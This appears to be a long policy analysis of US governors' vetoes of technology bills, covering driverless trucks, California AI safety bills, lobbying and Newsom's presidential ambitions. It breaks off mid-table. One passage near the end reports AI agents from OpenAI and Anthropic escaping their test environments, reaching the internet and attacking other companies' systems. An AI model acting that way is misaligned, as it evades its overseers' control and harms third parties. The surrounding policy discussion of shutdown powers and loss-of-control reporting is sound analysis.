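The main fight over autonomous vehicles has been about whether the law should require a trained person on board heavy trucks. Unions say that driverless trucks are dangerous and would eliminate jobs. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune (2023)). Companies that build the trucks call the requirement a ban. A truck that must carry a driver saves its owner no wages, which removes much of the reason to buy one.

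| Bill | Main rule | Governor's act |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | Human driver in autonomous trucks over 10,000 pounds | Newsom vetoed, Sept. 22, 2023 |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | The same, with crash reports | Newsom vetoed, Sept. 27, 2024 |
| Colorado HB 1122 (2025) | Licensed driver in autonomous commercial vehicles | Polis vetoed, May 2025 |
| Colorado bill (2026) | Restrictions on automated driving in commercial vehicles | Polis vetoed after the 2026 session |
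| Kentucky HB 7 (2024) | Permission for driverless vehicles on public roads | Beshear vetoed; legislature overrode, April 2024 |
| California AB 2502 (2026) | Drunk-driving law covers cars with driver assistance engaged | Newsom vetoed, Sept. 27, 2026 |

AB 316 of 2023 (unrelated to the 2025 AI liability law with the same number) would have required a trained driver in every autonomous vehicle above a set weight, from large delivery vans to the biggest trucks. Legislators passed it with 105 in favor, six against and nine not voting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Its sponsor, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, denied that it was a ban.

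Newsom called the bill "not needed at this time" (Carrier Management, 2023). FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* reported his reason, which was that existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate the trucks. The veto left the Department of Motor Vehicles, which is part of his administration, to decide when trucks could run with nobody on board.

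In October 2023, a few days after the veto, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Public confidence in the technology fell, which gave legislators some reason to hope for a different decision the next year. But the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, which supported Newsom's claim that it could act without a new law. When legislators passed AB 2286, he vetoed it too and cited his first veto, according to Safety+Health's *California governor again vetoes bill banning large driverless trucks*. The bill would have kept driverless trucks off the roads and required manufacturers to report any collision involving damage, injury or death within ten days.

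In the bargaining model, the governor's limit falls as current law gets stricter, which could explain why a governor would repeatedly refuse such bills. If the governor's own agency can write the rules, it can set current law at the level the governor wants. When both are at 4.5 on the earlier scale, the limit is also 4.5, so the governor gains nothing from even a slightly stricter bill. Legislators can then get a signature only by adding something else the governor wants.

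The model simplifies a good deal. An agency has its own procedures and may take years to write a rule, which the next governor can change. Signing AB 316 would have bound later administrations, which is what the unions wanted.

Polis, another Democrat, also vetoed two such bills in Colorado. The first, in 2025, would have required a licensed driver in autonomous commercial vehicles, and the second, in 2026, would have placed new restrictions on automated driving in trucks and other commercial vehicles. Axios quoted his objection that the 2026 bill would have kept Colorado from "being on the cutting edge of innovation". The unions that backed these bills and the companies that fought them matter to any explanation, but Democratic governors vetoed such bills four times in four years.

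### Kentucky, where the governor wanted the driver

In Kentucky the governor wanted more caution than the legislature did. House Bill 7, which the Republican legislature passed in 2024, set up a legal framework for driverless vehicles. Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, vetoed it, arguing that the state should first study the technology and test it for an extended period with a licensed person behind the wheel. His 2023 veto of a similar bill had stood, but legislators overrode this one in April 2024, and the bill became law.

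All three governors who vetoed truck or driverless vehicle bills in these years were Democrats. They disagreed about the substance, but the legislature had sent each of them a change he didn't want. A veto can help or hurt the industry, depending on what the bill would have done.

Anyone counting vehicle vetoes therefore has to record whether each bill restricted or permitted the technology, just as the death penalty study separated bills restricting executions from bills supporting them. HB 7 is not a technology safety bill in the sense used here, because its main purpose was to permit driverless vehicles. Counting it with the truck bills would make governors look more hostile to safety rules than they were. Beshear's veto should be grouped with Newsom's signatures, because Beshear was asking for more caution than the legislature wanted.

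The override rule affected the outcome as much as politics did. In Kentucky, a simple majority was enough to override the veto. In California, the veto of AB 316 stood even though seven-eighths of all legislators had voted for the bill.

### Drunk driving with the software on

Almost none of the usual explanations for vetoes apply to AB 2502, which makes the bill a test of them. In 2018 police found a Tesla driver unconscious on San Francisco's Bay Bridge, with more than twice the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. He argued that he had not been driving because the car was on autopilot. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's 2026 bill was meant to rule out that defense. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 79–0, and CalMatters' *AB 2502* lists 31 supporters, mostly police groups, and no opponents.

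The bill depended on how to describe a partly automated car. Engineers use a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, set by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time while the driver supervises. At Level 3, it does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the car doesn't rely on a person to step in.

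As introduced, AB 2502 would have defined "drive" in the drunk-driving laws to include intentionally moving a vehicle at SAE automation levels 0 to 3. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2026) pointed out that California law already used the SAE scale to define an autonomous vehicle. In July the Senate replaced the levels with "driver support features" that a person has to supervise. In August it added that driving did not include using features that need no supervision and never prompt a person to take over.

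Newsom vetoed the bill on September 27, 2026. He criticized its undefined terms, such as "driver support features," and warned that police and courts would have to settle questions about a car's software before deciding whether a drunk person had been driving. Under existing case law, prosecutors must show that the person intentionally moved the vehicle, even slightly. Under the bill, a defendant could have argued that his car's software fell into the excluded group. Newsom noted that the Tesla driver had been convicted under existing law.

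The Senate's rewording created the ambiguity that Newsom gave as his main reason for the veto. The version the Assembly first passed was not ambiguous in this way, because SAE had already defined its levels. Even the original wording might have been unnecessary, since the committee thought that someone in the driver's seat who intentionally acts to move the vehicle would probably already count as driving it.

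The veto had no obvious political motive. Newsom had just signed four other bills on drunk driving (LAist's *Newsom signs 4 new California DUI laws. Advocates want more next session* (2026)), and no company was on record opposing this one. Carmakers may have objected in private, but the simplest explanation is that his lawyers found a drafting fault. A unanimous vote may make such faults more likely, because nobody has an incentive to read the bill as an opponent would.

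### Why one second attempt worked

| First bill | What changed in the next one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3048 (2024) | Legislators dropped phone operating systems | Newsom signed AB 566 in 2025 |
| Vermont H.121 (2024) | Legislators passed the children's section separately | Scott signed it in 2025 |
| California AB 316 (2023) | The human driver stayed | Newsom vetoed AB 2286 in 2024 |
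| Colorado HB 1122 (2025) | The bill still restricted automated commercial vehicles | Polis vetoed the 2026 bill |
| Kentucky's 2023 bill | The permission for driverless vehicles stayed | Beshear vetoed HB 7; legislators overrode him |

Successor bills were signed when they dropped what the governor had objected to and vetoed when they kept it, as bargaining theory predicts. But there are only five cases, and legislators could make the concession more easily in some than in others. They could easily split AB 3048 because its rules for browsers and phones were separate provisions, but they could not split a requirement that a truck have a driver in the same way.

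Legislators could still have proposed a compromise on the truck rule, such as requiring a driver only for the first few years of commercial service or only above a higher weight. The unions may have preferred a veto to a law that accepted driverless trucks in principle. Because AB 316 had such broad support, another vote also carried little political risk for legislators, and they could tell union members that they had tried twice. This would fit Magar's account, in which politicians gain from voting for a bill whether or not it becomes law.

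After Newsom vetoed a human-driver bill in 2023, legislators could reasonably have thought that he wanted more time, since he had said the bill wasn't needed "at this time". His 2024 veto of the same kind of bill showed that a year had made no difference. Anyone forecasting the outcome of a third such bill under Newsom should have put the chance of a veto very high, regardless of the vote count.

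That forecast would not apply to the next governor. Newsom asked legislators to return to the issue of drunk driving in 2027 with a broader framework that treats different vehicle technologies consistently, and Consumer Reports hopes to work with them on privacy standards in the same session. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign or veto any bills they pass.

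## Does a concentrated industry get more of the vetoes it asks for?

Companies that build driverless trucks have gotten the vetoes they wanted four times in four years, each time from a Democratic governor whose party's union allies wanted the bill signed. A common explanation is that an industry with a few large firms can put more pressure on a governor than the many people a safety bill would protect.

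### Why a few firms organize more easily than many people

The argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favorable policy benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to win it, so each would like the others to pay for the lobbying.

Suppose a bill would cost an industry $100 million, and a campaign to stop it would cost $2 million. A firm with 40 percent of the market would lose $40 million, so it would gain by paying for the whole campaign, even though its rivals would benefit for free. In an industry of a hundred equal firms, each would lose $1 million, and none would pay for the campaign alone. The people the bill protects have even less reason to pay for a campaign individually. If a million users would each gain $100 from the bill, their total stake would equal the industry's, but none of them would spend more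 than $100 to get it passed.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A hundred firms with 1 percent each give an index of 100, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Some researchers use a scale from 0 to 1, on which the first two markets have indexes of 0.30 and 0.01.

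### Concentration, weight and unity

People also often call an industry "concentrated" when it accounts for a large share of the state's jobs, investment and tax revenue, or when its firms agree about a bill. Either could also influence a governor. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California. That number reflects the industry's importance to California, but not how the market is divided among the firms.

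Concentration, agreement among firms and economic weight don't always occur together. The few firms in driverless trucking are united against requiring human drivers, but their industry is still small. The few companies that build frontier models carry a lot of weight in California but often disagree about regulation.

The index also has to be calculated for a single market, but many technology bills regulate more than one. Virginia's HB 2094 would have applied to employers, lenders and landlords as well as the developers that sold them AI systems. A researcher could calculate an index for the developers, but most of the organizations with duties under the bill were in other industries.

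### Do concentrated industries lobby more?

Research supports Olson's argument less than its fame suggests. *Lobbying and the collective action problem* (Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle, 2014) cites an earlier review of 15 American studies, of which four gave mixed support and none clear support. The paper also uses World Bank surveys of 29,000 to 48,000 firms in 52 to 74 countries, which asked managers whether their firm had lobbied the government in the past two years and whether it belonged to a business association. Industry concentration predicted neither answer, whichever combination of other factors the analysis controlled for. The surveys mostly cover middle-income and developing countries, so they are an imperfect guide to American technology companies.

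The results may be weak partly because the relationship is not a straight line. Damania's *Polluters and collective action* mentions a study that found an inverted U, in which political activity rises with concentration and then falls. A firm that dominates its market can charge high prices without the government's help. Firms also have no reason to wait for their rivals when they lobby for benefits that only they receive, such as a lower tax bill.

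Two American studies found some sign of the effect. *The Determinants of Industry Political Activity, 1978–1986* (Grier, Munger and Roberts, 1994) examined corporate campaign contributions from 124 industries over five election cycles. Industries with more to gain from government gave more, but difficulty in acting together limited their contributions.

The strongest evidence comes from Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025). *Political Power and Market Power* uses two decades of data on mergers. Lobbying spending by the merging firms rose by 15 to 35 percent on average, or $70,000 to $180,000 a year for a typical firm, and it rose more in industries that were already concentrated. The paper's explanation, which differs from Olson's, is that merged firms can keep more of the gains from a favorable policy, which firms in a competitive market lose by cutting prices to win customers.

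Hart (2003), in *Political Representation in Concentrated Industries*, studied the political activity of the technology companies IBM, Intel, Microsoft, America Online and Cisco over time and concluded that Olson's theory had merit but could not explain that activity on its own.

### Does lobbying change the outcome?

*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller 2022) uses records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where interest groups must report which bills they lobby on and which side they take. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when groups opposed it. It strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but it did not win over legislators on the committee handling the bill. The records can't rule out that groups choose to lobby where they expect to win.

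Experiments can separate the effect of lobbying from lobbyists' choice of whom to approach, because the researcher makes that choice. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found that the lobbyists' expertise had no effect on legislators' positions. Lobbying might also work in other ways, which they did not test.

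The evidence on campaign money is mixed too. Jenkins (2011), in *The Influence of Interest Groups on State Legislative Behavior*, compared contributions with voting records in Colorado, Illinois and Missouri in 1997 and 1998, controlling for each legislator's party and ideology. Of 159 estimated effects, 34 (21 percent) were statistically significant at the 10 percent level or better. About 16 would have been significant by chance if money had no effect.

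Votes may be a poor measure of money's influence. Powell (2013), in *How money talks in state legislatures*, surveyed 2,982 state legislators and argued that contributions mostly affect the details of bills and whether they come to a vote. Powell quotes a former speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly, who thought special interest money "is mainly given to buy the status quo." A veto also preserves the status quo, so a governor may be a natural target for this kind of influence.

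Corporations give to governors' campaigns and to the party groups that support them. According to *Beyond Buckley*, an article on corporate political spending, 15 of the Republican Governors Association's top 20 donors in 2018 were corporations, which gave more than $25 million. Nine of the Democratic Governors Association's top 20 were corporations, which gave more than $7 million. The Center for Public Integrity found that Union Pacific, Anheuser-Busch and other groups had put at least $1.6 million into the campaign of Nebraska's governor, Pete Ricketts, although forecasters heavily favored him. Donors to a safe candidate are more likely to want access, or to support someone they agree with, than to be trying to change who wins.

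Researchers disagree about what companies get in return for political donations. A study summarized by Kellogg Insight (2017) found no sign that donations to politicians raised a company's value. But Wen's *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking* found that between 2002 and 2022, health insurers that donated more to politicians in high-corruption states received higher public insurance premiums and less regulatory scrutiny.

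No published study appears to measure whether industry concentration affects governors' vetoes. Research on concentration covers only how much firms lobby or donate, and research on lobbying is mostly about legislatures.

The data needed to answer this would be hard to assemble. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, collected more than 13 million positions that groups and individuals took on bills in 17 state legislatures, but most states don't require lobbyists to disclose which side they are on. Even with good records, comparing lobbying spending with vetoes could mislead. de Figueiredo and Cameron (2019), in *Endogenous Cost Lobbying*, analyzed more than 50,000 annual spending records from twelve states and found that groups spend more when the legislature is further from their views. If the same is true of governors, an industry will spend most where the governor is least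 likely to help, so heavy spending could accompany few vetoes even if lobbying works.

### The record, bill by bill

| Bill | Positions of companies and organized groups | Governor's act |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | OpenAI against, Elon Musk for, Anthropic neither | Vetoed |
| Virginia HB 2094 | US Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress against | Vetoed |
| New York A3411 | Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta against | Vetoed |
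| California AB 316 (2023) and AB 2286 | Driverless truck companies against, unions for | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic for, no endorsement from OpenAI | Signed |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Business Software Alliance against, OpenAI and Anthropic for | Signed |
| California SB 947 | California Chamber of Commerce against | Signed |

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it affected only a handful of companies, each with a lot at stake. Olson would expect companies in this position to lobby effectively, but they did not agree about the bill. OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI. Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, supported the bill but called the decision a "tough call". Anthropic had won amendments during the summer and told Newsom that the state needed some kind of AI regulation,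 but declined to support or oppose the final text.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, so a divided industry can still get a veto. The opponents also had help from outside the industry. Brice reported that Representative Nancy Pelosi urged Newsom not to sign. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher whose startup had raised $230 million, wrote that the bill would harm American innovation. Supporters included more than a hundred Hollywood stars, and a September 2024 poll found that nearly 80 percent of voters nationally favored the bill. Those voters were the dispersed group in Olson's theory, with little personal stake in the bill.

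The lobbying over Virginia's HB 2094 came mainly from broad coalitions. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses in every sector, wrote to Governor Glenn Youngkin in February 2025 to ask for a veto, according to CIO Dive. Chamber of Progress, a coalition funded by dozens of technology companies, estimated that complying would cost Virginia's AI innovators $290 million. In his veto message, Youngkin used one of the US Chamber's main arguments, that existing laws already covered many of the risks.

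That similarity is weak evidence of influence, because a Republican governor would probably have made the same argument without the letter. The case also counts against concentration as the cause, because the US Chamber, which got the veto it wanted, represents businesses across the economy rather than a concentrated industry.

Campbell reported from New York's disclosure records that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, both lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul on A3411, the accuracy-warning bill. He did not report which side they took, but Hochul's veto message suggests they may have opposed it. She objected that the warning would apply to artistic or expressive content that isn't meant to be factual, which is a more obvious worry for a film studio than for a chatbot maker.

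Hochul does not always side with technology companies. Earlier in 2026 she imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centers without waiting for the legislature, and made it a key part of her reelection campaign. As of late November she had not acted on a stricter moratorium that legislators passed and technology firms strongly opposed, and she has until the end of the year to decide. A veto would be the industry's second win in six weeks, but her own moratorium suggests she may already prefer a milder version.

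The New York case also suggests why governors veto broad bills more often. Requiring a warning on every generative AI system affects film studios and streaming services as well as AI companies, and all of these industries already have lobbyists in Albany. A bill on companion chatbots gives the studios little reason to get involved. Broad bills may therefore be vetoed more often partly because they draw more organized opponents, which is close to the opposite of Olson's argument about a few firms acting alone.

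The fight over the driverless truck bills had a concentrated interest on each side. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, wanted the human-driver requirement. A union has already solved Olson's collective action problem because it has staff, members' dues and a single leadership. The Teamsters' members also had their jobs at stake, far more than most people have at stake in a technology bill.

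The unions won easily in California's legislature, where only six members voted against AB 316. Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill, and the unions lost to another veto a year later. The companies' concentration can't explain both the legislature's vote and Newsom's veto, because it was the same at both times. Once the bill passed, the companies needed to persuade only Newsom, who already controlled the agency that regulated them.

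### A test from phones and browsers

Newsom's decisions on the opt-out setting for personal data are a clearer test of whether concentration matters. He vetoed AB 3048 because it required the setting in phone operating systems, then signed a version that covered only browsers. Apple and Google supply the operating systems for nearly all phones, and a market with only two firms has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 5,000.

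Concentration alone is not enough to get a veto. Although this veto, taken by itself, looks like a victory for two very large firms, the same two companies also lead the browser market, which is concentrated too. Newsom later signed AB 1043 and AB 2561, which both put duties on operating systems, including the two companies' phone systems.

The market alone can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later, because the leading AI developers were about as few, and about as important to California's economy, both times. Concentration might still explain why the AI industry gets more of the vetoes it asks for than some other industry does, but nobody has made that comparison.

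### When companies ask for a signature

Some AI companies have asked for regulation. Anthropic backed SB 53, while OpenAI did not endorse it, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 both companies endorsed AB 1405 and SB 813, two bills on independent AI audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it thought they would add a separate California regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Newsom signed both bills on September 9.

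These signings are evidence that the technology industry can't get a veto whenever it asks. They are weaker evidence against Olson's argument, since two companies with very large stakes did better than an association that represents many companies. The bills also required little of the two companies. According to Gizmodo, the standards that a new state commission will write under SB 813 are voluntary.

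SB 947 is a better counterexample, because it limits what employers can do and Newsom signed it over the opposition of the California Chamber of Commerce. He vetoed two other bills the Chamber opposed, AB 3048 before SB 947 and AB 1542 after it. But the Chamber represents employers in general, so its defeat on SB 947 shows that a broad business lobby can lose and doesn't show that a concentrated one would have.

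It is also unclear whether the endorsements influenced Newsom. OpenAI published its support for the two audit bills on the day he signed them. Curi (2026) reported in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* that the company had shifted its position on California's bills that week and might do the same in Massachusetts, where it supported a narrower bill than Anthropic did. Companies have good reason to endorse bills they expect to become law, so OpenAI may have endorsed these because it expected Newsom to sign them.

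Companies can also get what they want from a bill that becomes law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. An article from the Scholars Strategy Network calls the general tactic "constructive lobbying", in which a group offers to help with a bill it dislikes in return for changes. Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act also removed the clause that industry lobbyists had attacked. An industry with enough influence to change bills early may need few vetoes.

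### Do governors and companies simply agree?

Governors may veto these bills because they share the companies' views, whether or not anyone lobbies them. Lamont worried about driving away AI startups, and Polis wanted Colorado to be at the forefront of innovation. In bargaining terms, such a governor's preferred level of regulation is close to the industry's, so lobbying would accompany a veto without causing it. Newsom vetoed the drunk-driving bill even though it had no recorded opponents, which shows that a governor can veto a technology bill without any company publicly asking him to.

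It is hard to tell from outside whether a governor vetoed a bill because they agreed with the industry or because the industry influenced them, since the veto message would be the same either way. Companies also try to shape what governors believe, for instance by giving them estimates of a bill's cost, so a governor's sincere opinion may be partly a result of lobbying.

The best evidence would be a governor publicly taking a position before the industry lobbied and then reversing it. None of the bills in the table clearly fits. A researcher could also use Colorado's records, which Butler and Miller found detailed enough to show each group's side on each bill. Among bills with similar numbers of opponents, the researcher could compare those Polis signed with those he vetoed, and check whether opposition from a few large firms mattered more than opposition from many small ones. His 12 vetoes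 in 2026 are too few for this, but all the bills from his eight years in office might be enough.

### The threat to leave

Companies can also warn that they will move to another state. OpenAI argued that SB 1047 could drive businesses out of California. Governor Lamont raised the same worry in Connecticut that year.

The strength of an industry's threat to leave a state depends more on the industry's share of the state's economy than on its concentration, since a hundred small firms leaving together would cost the state as much as one large firm of the same combined size. Concentration still makes the threat easier to carry out, because a single large company can decide to move by itself.

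A company's threat to leave a state is more believable when the bill regulates something the company can move. New York's warning requirement would have applied to AI systems used in New York, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its offices to Texas. It would have had to stop serving New Yorkers, which would probably have cost it more than adding a warning. But a rule about trucks on California's roads doesn't apply in Texas, so a company can move its testing and investment there and still build the same product. The threat should therefore carry more weight against driverless truck bills than against most AI bills, and a governor who wants the trucks in the state has a reason to veto even if no company threatens to leave.

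## Do national ambitions make a governor veto more or less?

Governor Newsom says he has not decided whether to run for president in 2028, but commentators mostly assume that he will, and they have used his ambitions to explain opposite behavior. The American Spectator's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, an opinion piece on California's AB 1064 chatbot bill, argued that a governor with his plans would not "crush the tech industry". An NBC News article, *Gavin Newsom takes a populist turn on AI*, linked his later move toward stricter rules to the expected campaign. If ambition can explain both a veto and a signature, it doesn't predict either unless we also know whom the governor is trying to please.

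### Two opposed predictions

A governor who wants the presidency needs donors, primary voters and moderates from other states. Technology executives can fund a national campaign, and a veto may reassure moderates that the governor is not hostile to business. On that reasoning, ambition should lead to more vetoes. But a governor who signs a popular safety bill can claim to have led on an issue that Congress has neglected, so ambition could also lead to fewer vetoes.

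The earlier bargaining example can produce both predictions. Current law is at 2 on the strictness scale, and the governor prefers 4.5 and accepts any bill up to 7. Suppose the governor now weighs an outside audience's preferred level equally with their own.

| Audience the governor courts | Level the audience prefers | Level the governor now aims for | Accepts bills up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 | 7 |
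| Donors wary of regulation | 3 | 3.75 | 5.5 |
| Voters who want strict rules | 7 | 5.75 | 9.5 |

The governor vetoes a bill at 8 in the first two rows and signs it in the third. In general, the limit moves by 2*w*(*a* − *p*), where *w* is the weight the governor gives the audience, *a* is the level the audience prefers and *p* is the level the governor prefers. Ambition makes a veto more likely if the audience wants less regulation than the governor does, and less likely if it wants more.

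A governor's decision also depends on how much each group cares about a bill. Donors in the industry follow a technology bill closely, while most voters who favor it will never hear of it. If voters start to care about the issue, a governor may give their views more weight and switch from vetoing to signing, even if nobody has changed their mind about the policy. The governor's party also matters, because Republican and Democratic primary voters may reward different decisions.

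### What research on governors can contribute

Warner (2022), in *Measuring Executive Ideology and Its Influence*, cites ambition theory, the idea that politicians already try to please the voters they will need for their next office. Warner takes this as a reason to expect consistency. If an ambitious governor has been acting for the next electorate all along, comparing the governor's decisions before and after a campaign becomes likely would understate the effect of ambition.

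Warner scored governors' ideology based on who donates to whom, using 103 million campaign contributions. The scores cover 152 of the 223 people who served as governor between 1991 and 2013. They predicted governors' decisions in office, though they seemed more informative for Democrats than for Republicans. In four models of how liberal a state's policies were, the governor's ideology explained at least as much of the variation as the legislature's and two to eight times as much as public opinion.

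These results, which Warner calls preliminary, count against the idea that governors mainly follow voters. But the models measure opinion within each state, and a presidential candidate also has to please people in other states. The scores also can't separate conviction from strategy, because a governor may attract like-minded donors or adopt views that donors like. Warner did not test whether ambition changes vetoes. For technology bills, the evidence on that question is a comparison of a few governors, of whom Newsom is the best documented.

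### Newsom from 2024 to 2026

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee for president. A Harris victory would probably have kept him out of the 2028 race, so his own campaign was a more distant prospect than it was two years later. The veto gave companies what they wanted, but Newsom also made commitments to people who wanted regulation. He announced the same day that leading AI experts would help California design workable rules, and he promised to keep working with the legislature in its next session (Governor of California, 2024).

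Newsom presented the next year's bill, SB 53, as a compromise. Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025) reported that he said at a New York event with former President Bill Clinton, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." He signed the bill five days later. Times of San Diego (2025) reported one observer's view that a law supported by AI companies could help him in a presidential race by making him look both pro-growth and responsive to voters.

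Newsom kept some distance from the strictest Democrats on AI into 2026. In March he told Axios (2026) that he was "not a 'doomer'", and Axios described him as more optimistic about AI than many on his party's left. By April, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described him as positioning himself as the opposite of President Trump on AI.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, and he released their report in Washington on November 18. The table compares the order and the report with the vetoed bill, using the text of State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) and the summary in the Governor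 of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | September 2026 order | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | Agencies study a "kill switch" that outsiders verify | State can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Agencies study placing auditors inside labs | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
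| Incidents | Developers report them to the attorney general | Agencies study adding loss-of-control incidents | Broader reporting |
| Companies covered | Developers of the largest models | Mostly large frontier developers | Baseline standards for all AI developers |

The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap resembles the limits on releasing risky products that Newsom had refused most consistently. The baseline standards for all developers fit his 2024 veto message, in which he objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. But those standards would also be broad, and he has vetoed other bills for being too broad.

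Newsom opens his 2026 order with nearly the same count of California's leading AI companies that he cited when he vetoed SB 1047, but this time he uses it as evidence that a state can regulate the industry without losing it. The industry's importance to California therefore can't explain the change in his position by itself.

Newsom emphasized national politics when he presented the report. Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026) quotes Politico, which described the plan as a model for the country from a governor preparing a likely presidential run. The same day, Newsom said that regulating AI should be "table stakes", or a minimum requirement, for any serious 2028 candidate (Datoc, 2026, *Newsom says AI regulation should be 'table stakes' for any 2028 candidate*). If he believes that, his national ambitions now give him a reason to sign AI bills.

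Newsom has not given up on the industry's donors, though, so both audiences in the model still matter. In early December, Political Wire's *Newsom Offers Big Tech CEOs a Way Back to Democrats* (2026) quoted his message to technology executives who had backed Trump: "I'm for addition, not subtraction."

### Announcements and decisions

The order and the report are weaker evidence than signing a bill. In the order, Newsom asked for advice on whether the new requirements would be feasible and effective, and stated that it created no enforceable rights against the state. It also set deadlines of May 1 and December 1, 2027, both after he leaves office, for putting two new auditing laws into effect. He will not have to decide on most of the bills that come out of the report, or answer for their costs. Magar's model, in which politicians gain from taking a position whatever happens to the policy,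 fits Newsom's actions here at least as well as it fits those of legislators.

Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In September, LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's guidelines. Becerra will decide whether to sign any resulting bills, so his decisions in 2027 will test the policy's political value better than Newsom's speech does.

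Newsom's decisions changed less than his rhetoric. He vetoed six of the 25 bills (24 percent) on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's 2025 list and one of the thirteen that Frankfurt Kurnit reviewed for 2026. The difference could be due to chance. If the seven vetoes had fallen at random among the 38 bills, the 2026 list would have contained one or none about 22 percent of the time. Adding two other 2026 vetoes, of the drunk-driving bill and the bill on secret recordings, gives three out of fifteen, or 20 percent. Different groups chose the lists for different purposes, so they can't establish a trend in either direction.

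The same week as the order, Newsom vetoed three bills that unions or environmental groups had backed. Walters (2026), in *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes*, called this a move toward the center that won praise from the right. The best known bill, AB 1383, had passed almost unanimously and would have increased pensions for some public employees and lowered the retirement age for public safety workers from 57 to 55.

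Newsom may have meant those vetoes to appeal to moderate voters in 2028, but angering unions would be an odd way to win a Democratic primary, and he gave a budgetary reason for rejecting the pension bill. He also won't be running for reelection as governor, so he has less to lose by angering California's unions. Even if ambition did play a part, it favored vetoes on pensions but more regulation on AI, so a single estimate of how much ambition raises a governor's veto rate would hide these opposite effects.

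### Public opinion on AI

Public opinion explains less of the change than one might expect, because regulation was already popular in 2024. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that year although nearly 80 percent of voters nationally favored it, which suggests that popularity alone is not enough to get an ambitious governor's signature.

Asking voters whether they favor a bill does not measure how much they care about it. Support is near 80 percent and has little room to grow, so repeating the question would probably reveal less than asking whether a candidate's position on AI would change a person's vote. Answers to the second question would help estimate the weight *w* in the model, but comparing them across years would require pollsters to use the same wording each time.

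There are other signs that AI became a more important political issue. Curi reported in September 2026 that legislators in 47 states were considering more than 600 AI bills, up 24 percent from the year before. Curi also reported that politicians in both parties, including Republicans running for governor in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, were using hostility to data centers against their opponents. That week, Harris called for slowing the development of advanced AI. In 2024, by contrast, Representative Nancy Pelosi had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, so signing it would have meant defying one of the most powerful Democrats in the country.

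Kuang attributes Newsom's change of position to public alarm over several events. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

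A governor with no interest in the presidency could have responded to these incidents in the same way. Within the same few months, the systems had become more dangerous, voters more worried and companies more willing to accept rules. Curi noted that Newsom's position on a kill switch matched what the leading labs were already working on. When voters and likely donors agree, a governor can please both, so we can't tell from the decision which group matters more to the governor.

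In March 2026 Newsom issued an order on state purchasing that could require AI companies to attest to their safeguards to win contracts. R Street Institute's *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*, a commentary from a think tank that favors limited government, quoted critics' view that he was responding to the Trump administration's AI policy. A Democrat could have that motive without wanting to be president, but opposing Trump also helps in a Democratic primary, so the motive is hard to separate from presidential ambition.

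### Governors with and without a national campaign

Comparing Newsom with other governors helps a little, because their ambitions differ.

| Governor | National campaign | Can run for governor again? | Decisions on technology safety bills |
|---|---|---|---|
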